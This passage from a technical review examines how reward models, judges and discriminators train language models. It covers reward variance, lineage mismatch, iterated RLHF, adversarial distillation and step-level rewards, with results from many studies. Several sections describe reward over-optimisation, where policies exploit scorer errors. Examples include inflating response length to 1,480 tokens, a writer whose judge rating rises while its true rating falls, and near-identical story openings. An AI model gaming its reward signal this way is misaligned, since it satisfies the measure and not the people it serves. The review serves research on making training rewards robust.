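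probability of the response × (its score − policy's average score)

A response has little effect on training if it is rare or if its score is close to the average. When the reward variance is low, every response meets at least one of these conditions.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses, A, B and C, scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.82. C is much better than B, so the ranking is correct but the gap between their scores is too small. One policy writes all three, and another almost always writes B or C.

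| | Score | Varied policy: probability | Rate of change | Narrow policy: probability | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | −0.20 | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 25% | +0.10 | 50% | −0.005 |
| C | 0.82 | 25% | +0.10 | 50% | +0.005 |
| Reward variance | | 0.164 | | 0.0001 | |

The varied policy quickly learns to avoid A. The narrow policy could still improve a lot by choosing C over B, but its training signal is about twenty times weaker.

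Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ constant / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. All else being equal, the bound is about 12 times as long for the narrow policy, since (0.164 / 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 12. The bound applies to progress on both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low reward variance was already known to make the gradient small. The proof adds that the gradient can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too.

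The bound gives only a minimum training time. Its constant gets smaller as responses get longer, and the real slowdown can be worse than the bound implies. For example, with no KL penalty, dividing every score by 10 makes idealised training take exactly ten times as long but raises the bound by a factor of only 4.6.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The lower bound holds for any language model that generates text one token at a time in the usual way. Two other results require tabular policies, and all the proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

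A reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy improves. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one that trains it much faster. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others, so with 1,000 possible responses, it could rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly.

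The second result is that changing the policy can change which reward model leads to faster learning. Suppose a question has two good answers, one using an equation and one using a diagram. One reward model gives a high score only to the equation, and another only to the diagram. A policy that often writes equations and almost never draws diagrams learns quickly from the first reward model but extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits, even if both policies start with the same average quality. In this reference's terms, each reward model is limited by optimisation for one of the policies.

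Razin and colleagues constructed these extreme cases for the proofs. Their experiments give a better idea of how much the choice of reward model matters in practice.

### Experiments with several language models

In the first experiment, ArmoRM, a strong reward model, served as the true reward, and the learner was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the learner and from other models. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but lowered the variance.

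This sixth model improved the learner much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early on, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward, but the true reward it achieved levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

The researchers' rescaling of the scores helps explain this result. They gave each reward a total variance of 1 across all prompts and responses, so the reported reward variance is roughly the share that lies between responses to the same prompt. This share was only 26% for the true reward, compared with 31% to 63% for the five learned models. The rest came from differences between prompts, which can't help a policy choose between responses to the same prompt.

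Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in true reward, while accuracy on the learner's own responses correlated at −0.28. The sample is small and includes one artificial model. In three variations of the experiment, the correlation for reward variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, so 0.83 probably overstates how well reward variance predicts success.

The second experiment is closer to reusing a reward model. The researchers used each of four public reward models to train six language models. The table gives the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, averaged over three runs. The researchers gave the "Tuned" models supervised training, while the "Instruct" models are the developer's own instruction-following versions.

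| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B, tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 | **0.320** |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
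| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.091 |

The best reward model changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for the tuned Llama-3.2-1B and worst for the Instruct version of the same model. But some of these differences are within the variation between runs. In a repeat of three of the rows with another training algorithm, GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the tuned Llama-3.2-1B. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B's lead over GRM-Llama-3.2-3B grew, with gains of 0.131 and 0.067 respectively.

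All 24 combinations improved the true reward, so a poor choice of reward model only reduced the gain. However, the runs were short, which left little time for over-optimisation. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best choice for four of the six policies and also had the highest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, so a general ranking of reward models was still somewhat useful.

High reward variance did not guarantee the largest rise in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy, and training with it always produced the largest rise in its own score. It never produced the largest rise in true reward, because it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses.

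### What normalising the scores can repair

An obvious remedy for low variance is to enlarge the differences between scores. GRPO does this separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses and replaces each score with

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the narrow policy writes four Bs and four Cs, their normalised scores are −1 and +1, just as they would be if the gap between B and C were 0.8 instead of 0.02. Normalisation therefore solves the problem of gaps that are correct but small. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that normalisation speeds up training under certain assumptions. In tests on maths problems, the benefit was most consistent in the middle of training.

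*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that normalisation can't help when all the scores in a group are identical. If a policy writes C only once in 10,000 responses, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight will include it. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes how strong supervised fine-tuning can concentrate a policy so much that the training signal disappears. It proposes training the policy to produce responses of different quality on request, so each group contains a mixture.

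Normalisation also magnifies errors. If each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical B outscores a typical C about 39% of the time. Normalisation gives these mistakes as much weight as a correct comparison between very different responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

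Whether normalisation helps depends on how noisy the reward is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that not dividing by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a learned Bradley–Terry-style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. A frozen reward model applied to an unfamiliar policy is likely to be noisy, so normalisation could do harm there.

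Multiplying all scores by the same number has a similar weakness, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad responses, but the best way to raise reward variance is still an open question.

### Selecting responses and training on them

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response is picked. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

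*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen responses' average results on seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions.

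A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still choose poorly among a given policy's outputs, because the benchmark's responses come from other models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on a policy's own checked outputs made it better at selecting image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used to train many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

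Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu lineage and had been trained on the kinds of prompts used in PPO. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. The worst scored 6.1 on it, and training with that model reduced the policy's score to 38.0.

### The cost of a different lineage

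Five other reward models had good benchmark scores but produced worse policies. Some were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and others were trained only on Skywork, a different collection of preferences. The table compares reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their data. A range means there were two such models.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
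|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

With the same preference data, switching from a Tulu-based to a Llama-based reward model lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, out of a total gain from training of about 6. Switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points.

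The Llama-based models were also the best at choosing among 16 responses from the same Tulu policy, so they could rank the responses the policy wrote before training. The problem appeared only when the policy trained on their scores.

The mismatch was fairly mild. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so both split text into the same units, because using different tokenizers is complicated to set up. The Tulu and Llama Instruct models also both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Their later training still made them different enough to cause a mismatch, but using a reward model built from a later training stage wasn't always a problem. The earlier Tulu policy scored 59.8 and 59.9 when trained with two reward models built from a Tulu model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

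The experiments do not isolate the cause. These are some possibilities:

- The Llama-based models may have had low reward variance on the Tulu policy's responses.
- The scores may have been on a scale that didn't suit the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but this is only a small change.
- The scores may have become less accurate as the policy changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy example, where the true reward rose and then fell until the researchers refitted the reward model.
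- The reward models may have pulled the policy towards Llama's style. In a separate test, reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did.

Every PPO run started from the Tulu policy, so Llama-based reward models might be poor training rewards for any policy, including Llama's own. Training a Llama Instruct policy on both kinds of reward model would help test whether this is true.

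A reward model can also improve a language model of a different lineage. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on Gemma improved both Pythia and Llama policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with seven reward models of various sizes. All seven raised its score on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, from 6.76 to between 6.81 and 7.12.

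Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the trained model itself. This is sensible when the preference data are available, because the developer can then train a new reward model from the policy's own lineage. If the developer has downloaded a reward model whose data are private, the only option is to test it on the new policy.

### Better evaluators that trained worse writers

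Judges can show the same gap between evaluating responses and training on them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this gap in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as preferences, and then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts. Answer-Only judges learned from examples to name the better story immediately, while Thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing first.

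The Thinking judges agreed with the reference more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers froze the judges and used them to train new writers. At each step, the writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made the writer more likely to produce stories like the winner.

In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the less accurate Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. Its lead averaged 126 Elo points across all eight, or about a 67% win rate in direct comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference in rating excluded zero in five of the eight.

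The size of the writer also mattered. The next table compares the two kinds of judge, each with 4 billion parameters, in runs of about 460 steps. A positive lead means the Answer-Only judge did better.

| Writer's parameters | Answer-Only lead in peak Elo (95% interval) | When the Thinking-trained writer peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | Near the end |
| 1.7 billion | +113 (43 to 176) | Near the end |
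| 4 billion | +135 (49 to 241) | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | +302 (158 to 573) | About step 130 |

The same frozen Thinking judge was useful for most of the training run with a small writer but for less than a third of the run with the largest. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they did not test this. If they are right, a judge that worked well for one model could fail earlier in training when developers reuse it on a larger one.

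The 4-billion-parameter writer also clearly over-optimised. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own Thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions of change are comparable.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The reference judge was an Answer-Only model, and all the models belonged to the Qwen3 family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A larger Qwen3 judge compared the best stories from two of the settings and chose the Answer-Only writer's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. No people rated the stories, and each setting had only one training run.

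Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. When the judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the Answer-Only writer's stories at its peak began with the same line.

To avoid comparing different kinds of judge, Raychev and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they saved a Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a writer. The step-300 version agreed with the reference on more story pairs than the step-250 version (82.3% compared with 79.2%), but the step-250 version trained the better writer. Both figures come from stories written by people, whereas the judges had to compare stories written by a language model while training the writers.

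## Reward models updated while the language model trains

A frozen reward model or judge becomes less reliable as the language model's responses grow less like the ones it was trained to score. The obvious remedy is to keep updating it, as GAN training does with the discriminator. This usually helps the language model being trained, but few researchers have tested whether the resulting reward model also works for a different language model.

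### New comparisons between rounds

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic repeatedly collected human comparisons of their latest models' responses, because their reward model had too little data on very good responses to score them reliably. Meta also collected new comparisons as it trained Llama 2 in 2023. Researchers call this iterated RLHF, because each round repeats the standard RLHF procedure with new comparisons.

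Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small scale, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models that mostly had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human annotators and measured the final quality. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, quality stayed well above that collapsed level even at large distances. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

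Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. Using only the newest ones, or a fixed-size sample from every round, was better than stopping after one round but worse than keeping everything. Keeping everything gives four times as much data by the fourth round, and the fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit probably came from the amount of data rather than the variety of policies that produced it.

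Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging did almost as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. This could help a developer who has kept old reward models but not the comparisons used to train them.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy and found that restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Starting partway between the last round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with restarting within four rounds, and runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

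Restarting the policy from the supervised model makes each round a mild retraining test, because the reward model was trained on responses from a policy that had already been through reinforcement learning. Even when all of the reward model's data came from the previous round's policy, it guided the restarted policy better than the first round's reward model had.

This result is more encouraging than McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, where rewards fitted mostly to good running trained beginners poorly. A supervised language model already writes reasonable responses, so a reward model trained on later responses probably has less trouble scoring the supervised model's mistakes. But every learner here had the same starting parameters and training algorithm, so the test provides little evidence about how well the reward models would train a different language model.

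### Reweighting old comparisons

New human comparisons are expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama refit the reward model to the old comparisons, but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair of responses, a and b, is

(current probability of a × current probability of b) / (starting probability of a × starting probability of b)

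If training has made one response three times as likely and the other twice as likely, their comparison gets a weight of 6.

The researchers argue that a frozen reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses can still mislead the policy as it changes, if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model's score can only be a straight-line function of length. If the starting policy writes between 30 and 80 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards. A policy trained on this score may soon write 200 words, where the best-fitting line would slope downwards.

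The learned objective is limited by what its training data covers. It is not relative to a policy by definition, because people's preferences are the same for both policies. Adding comparisons of longer summaries would help if the network were also flexible enough to fit a curve, but adding more data from the starting policy would not.

In practice, Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model once or twice during training. Each time, they also change the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its latest version instead of its original one. They used a larger reward model to compare the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. Pythia-1B's win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with two refits, averaged over three runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains were only about 3 points when the same two language models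 were trained as chatbots.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the change to the KL penalty. The researchers tested the parts of their method separately, with one run each:

| Training method for Pythia-1B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| New KL penalty and one reward-model refit | 68.6% |
| New KL penalty and two reward-model refits | 71.7% |

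The small effect of the first refit is not surprising, because the language-model experiments used weights close to 1. To reduce noise, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007 and a weight of e^−100 into about 0.9.

In principle, the same formula could adapt old comparisons to a new language model by using the new model's probabilities in the numerator. But the developer would also need the probabilities from the model that wrote the responses, which are often unavailable for public datasets. If the new model rarely writes anything like the old responses, reweighting them can't supply the missing information. The experiments cover only policies that started from the model that wrote the responses.

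### Using the policy's progress as labels

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update the reward model without any new human labels. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the ranking.
2. The old and new versions of the policy answer the same prompts. The reward model trains on these pairs, with the new version's response labelled as the better one.

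The second step assumes that training has improved the policy. If the policy has instead learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the labels make the error worse. For example, if the reward model overrates long responses, the new policy writes longer ones, and the labels then train the reward model to prefer length even more.

Shi and colleagues add two safeguards. They choose the policy checkpoint whose responses most often outscore the old policy's, and discard pairs in which the old policy's response scores much higher. These steps can remove noisy labels, but both rely on the current reward model's scores, so they can't detect an error the reward model makes consistently.

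Despite this risk, both models improved in the experiments. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was a public one also built on Llama 3. After two updates, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of the net gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after repeated DPO with the original reward model.

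The researchers then used the updated reward models to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model that came from a different developer and was not involved in the updates. This is the clearest available test of whether a reward model updated alongside one language model can train another.

| Reward model used to train Mistral | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 15.8% |
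| Original | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| After one update with Llama | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| After two updates with Llama | 46.8% | 51.0% |

Adapting the reward model to Llama made it 4.8 points better for training Mistral, so it must have learned something useful about responses in general. One likely reason is that the reward model was already broadly trained and each update started from that original version. Restarting kept it from forgetting most of what it had learned, which can happen to a GAN discriminator.

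The conditions also favoured transfer. DPO uses the reward model only to rank responses, whereas Malik and colleagues found the lineage penalty when the policy trained on the scores with PPO. Mistral trained for only one round, which left little time for over-optimisation. The raw win rate rose by 8.2 points, much more than the length-adjusted one, so some of the apparent improvement may simply be longer responses. The experiment also did not include a reward model updated alongside Mistral itself, which would be needed to measure how much of the benefit still depends on the first learner.

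### A discriminator as the reward model

Developers often want to train a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" that they can use only through a paid service. They can read the teacher's responses but not its probabilities, so they can't train the student to match those probabilities directly. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which uses a discriminator instead.

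The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. For each prompt, it trains with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the student's. The student then trains with GRPO, using the discriminator's scores as rewards, and the two updates alternate throughout training.

GAD labels the student's latest response as the worse one, which is the opposite of what Mutual-Taught does. If the student learns to write long responses because they score well, those responses appear among the negative examples in the next updates, and the discriminator can learn to lower their score. But GAD can't detect when the student's response is better than the teacher's.

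With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student improved from 48.7 to 50.8, as scored by GPT-4o. Ordinary supervised training on the teacher's responses reached 49.2, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. The student's score fell to 49.7 when the student skipped initial training on the teacher's responses, and to 49.0 when the discriminator skipped it. Ye and colleagues suggest that a student without this training is too easy to tell from the teacher, which resembles the problem Arjovsky and Bottou described for image GANs.

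To test the value of updating the discriminator, the researchers also gave a student one pass of supervised training, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it to train the student. After about 300 steps, the student was writing excessively long responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

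The result shows the danger of freezing a discriminator, but it doesn't show how well GAD's final discriminator would work for a new student. The frozen discriminator had trained only on responses from one early student, so it had never encountered the overlong responses that it later scored too highly. A discriminator from the end of a GAD run has trained against many versions of the student, so it might be harder to exploit, or it might no longer detect the mistakes of early versions. To find out, researchers would need to freeze it and train a new student on it.

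### How a frozen discriminator came to reward length

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a discriminator simple enough that we can see what went wrong. It scores a response with a weighted sum of eight properties, their squares and their products. The properties are helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, the response's length, and how much of the response belongs to each of several topics.

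The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children, using a separate discriminator for each audience. In the main comparison, the policy had already had supervised training on the same responses, and the discriminators either stayed frozen or kept training on the policy's recent output.

With frozen discriminators, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although GPT-5.1's responses averaged only 532. This happened because the discriminators' weights rewarded length. For the adult audience, the score included 2.57 times the length plus 2.75 times its square, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. If we ignore the product terms, growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the score by about 2.4, which multiplies the estimated odds that GPT-5.1 wrote the response by more than 10.

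By the end of training, the frozen discriminators correctly scored GPT-5.1's response above the policy's only 7.6% of the time. With updated discriminators, this figure stayed near 54% and the average response length stayed near 648 tokens.

The next table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Properties available to the discriminator | Frozen | Updated |
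|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Nearly all of the damage from freezing the discriminator came from one property, its direct measure of length. A discriminator without that measure worked almost as well frozen as updated. This suggests that developers could reuse a frozen discriminator more safely if they removed the properties that a policy can exploit most easily. But removing them is much simpler when the discriminator uses eight named properties than when it is a neural network that reads the whole response.

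Wiliński and colleagues also applied their method to Gemma 3 4B and raised its win rate from 50.1% after supervised training to 61.8%. They fitted new discriminators to Gemma's responses, so the result shows that the procedure can transfer to another model family, but not whether the trained discriminators can.

### Keeping older responses in the training data

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's current responses, so it can forget mistakes that the student has stopped making. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) replaces half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The student still trains only on its own new responses.

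They prove that the discriminator's best possible score for a response is

log(teacher's probability / probability among the negative examples) + a constant for each prompt

This is the language-model counterpart of the GAN formula, and its score is also relative by definition. The constant has no effect because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt.

In their example, a response is either A or B, and the teacher chooses A 80% of the time. The current student chooses A only 20% of the time, but recent versions of the student chose it 50% of the time. The first two rows of the table show this example. The last two extend it to a student that has matched the teacher, with the same older responses in the pool.

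| Current student's share of A | Negative examples | Share of A among negatives | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Current only | 20% | 2.77 |
| 20% | Half older | 35% | 2.01 |
| 80% | Current only | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | Half older | 65% | 0.77 |

Early in training, the older responses make the reward less sensitive to a temporary change in the student. Once the student matches the teacher, the discriminator still scores A above B because of the older responses, so it could still train a new student to prefer A. Without them, it would give A and B the same score.

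But the same preference would push the current student past 80% and away from the teacher. A long memory would therefore make the final discriminator more reusable but less accurate for its own student.

Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 comparisons, which covers only the last 16 of several hundred updates. This is enough to smooth the reward from one update to the next, but the pool loses the student's early mistakes, which a hall of fame would keep. So the final discriminator may still be poor at correcting a student early in training.

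The method improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the student and the judge. The students were a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model, and three language models judged them on four sets of prompts. Using the older responses gave better results in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these combinations share prompts and trained models, so they are far from independent. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on the current student's responses fell below chance once with the method and six times with GAD.

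A smaller experiment comes closer to testing reuse. The researchers took the final discriminators from a GAD run and a persistent-negative run and had both score the same responses to 128 new prompts. The responses came from the early student that both runs had started from. Within groups of eight responses, the two discriminators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.80.

So two discriminators that had finished training with different students gave largely similar scores to a third student's outputs. The students never came close to matching GPT-5, and in the run described above, the discriminators distinguished student from teacher about 90% of the time on average. Their scores therefore hadn't become flat the way they do when a GAN generator matches its data, which makes the agreement less surprising.

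The agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right, because both discriminators began from the same checkpoint and could share its mistakes. The experiment also covers only one pair, and the researchers didn't train the early student again on either frozen discriminator.

### Updating step-level rewards from final answers

Reward models that score each step are harder to update during training because each update seems to need new labels for every step. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimating these labels from completions takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole solutions. The paper's method, PRIME, updates the reward model without step labels, using only a check of the final answer.

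PRIME's reward model is a language model. Each token's reward is based on a log ratio of two models' probabilities, as with the expert–reference pairs for Qwen3-8B. PRIME compares the reward model with a frozen reference model and multiplies the log ratio by a constant. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training the reward model raises this score for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others, so a score of 0.4 means an estimated 60% chance that the answer is correct. The program checks the policy's answers anyway, so it can update the reward model at every training step without extra labels.

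The policy, reward model and reference model all start as copies of the same model, so every token reward is zero at first. The reward model learns entirely from the policy's own attempts. Cui and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model that had already had some supervised training. Its average on seven maths and coding benchmarks rose from 28.8 to 41.0 in 240 steps, compared with 36.9 when it was rewarded only for final answers. After 592 steps it reached 43.9.

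This comparison shows that adding step-level rewards helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model during training. Cui and colleagues report that these updates were key to the method's success. They also found that starting the reward model as a copy of the policy, with no reward training, worked better than starting with one they had trained specially for the purpose. This is evidence against reusing a ready-made reward model.

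*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a step-level reward model that was trained on 10,000 attempts by an earlier policy and then not updated. As the new policy trained, the reward model gave it steadily higher scores, but its success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the reward model's training data, or that there may have been too little data to begin with.

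PRIME's updates have an advantage over Mutual-Taught's because they use an answer checker, which can correct the reward model. If the policy starts producing a style of reasoning that scores highly but leads to wrong answers, the next update lowers that style's score. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) makes the reward depend more directly on its learner. It uses the same kind of ratio for agents that act over many steps, but the reference model is the policy from just before the latest update. Suppose the reward model gives an action a probability of 60%. The log ratio is 1.10 if the previous policy gave the action 20%, and zero if it already gave 60%. A frozen copy of this reward would keep rewarding improvements over one old policy, including those a new learner had already made.

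### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model direct information about the policy. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. R2M feeds the hidden states from the policy's last layer into the reward model, along with the response. A small trainable module selects the useful parts of these hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the text.

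After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer. For each prompt, it uses the highest-scoring response as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores in a group, because late in training the responses become similar and their scores nearly equal.

The researchers tested several versions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy:

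| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% |
| Ordinary, scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M without training | 24.4% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they contain no new information about what people prefer. The noise version's failure suggests that the hidden states provided something the text alone did not. R2M's accuracy on held-out human-style comparisons rose from 69.2% before training to 78.6% afterwards, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary reward model.

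R2M resembles V₀, the critic that receives a list of problems its learner has attempted, because both give the evaluator information that identifies the learner. But a list of results means the same thing for any language model, whereas each network encodes information differently in its hidden states. When R2M had not yet learned to interpret Llama's hidden states, they were about as useful as noise, and the policy ended up worse than with an ordinary frozen reward model. Connecting a trained R2M to a new policy would probably cause similar trouble until developers retrained the module. If the new policy's hidden states had a different length, the module could not take them as input at all.

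## Judges trained on one generation of models and used on the next

Developers can keep updating a reward model while one language model trains, but they often build a judge once and use it on later models. Those models may give better answers than any the judge trained on, or they may be related to the judge. Developers eventually replace the judge too, which can change the scores for the same answers.

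### A swap test across two generations

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on answers from one generation of models could assess answers from another. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of nine language models. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong models, which were generally newer, 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the weak models were right 34% to 43% of the time and the strong models 56% to 69%.

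The judge is given two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect, and has to pick the correct one. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge can't succeed by recognising the style of a better model. The right verdict depends only on which answer is correct, so it doesn't change with the learner. The judge can still fail if its training didn't cover the kind of answers a learner produces.

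The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, and never used a judge's own answers in its training data. GPT-4o wrote example verdicts with explanations. The supervised recipe used only the correct verdicts, DPO used both correct and incorrect ones, and a third recipe combined the two losses. A verdict counts as accurate only if the judge picks the right answer in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%.

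The table gives the results for Mistral-24B trained with DPO and tested on new DeepScaleR questions.

| Judge's training data | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Weak models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Strong models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

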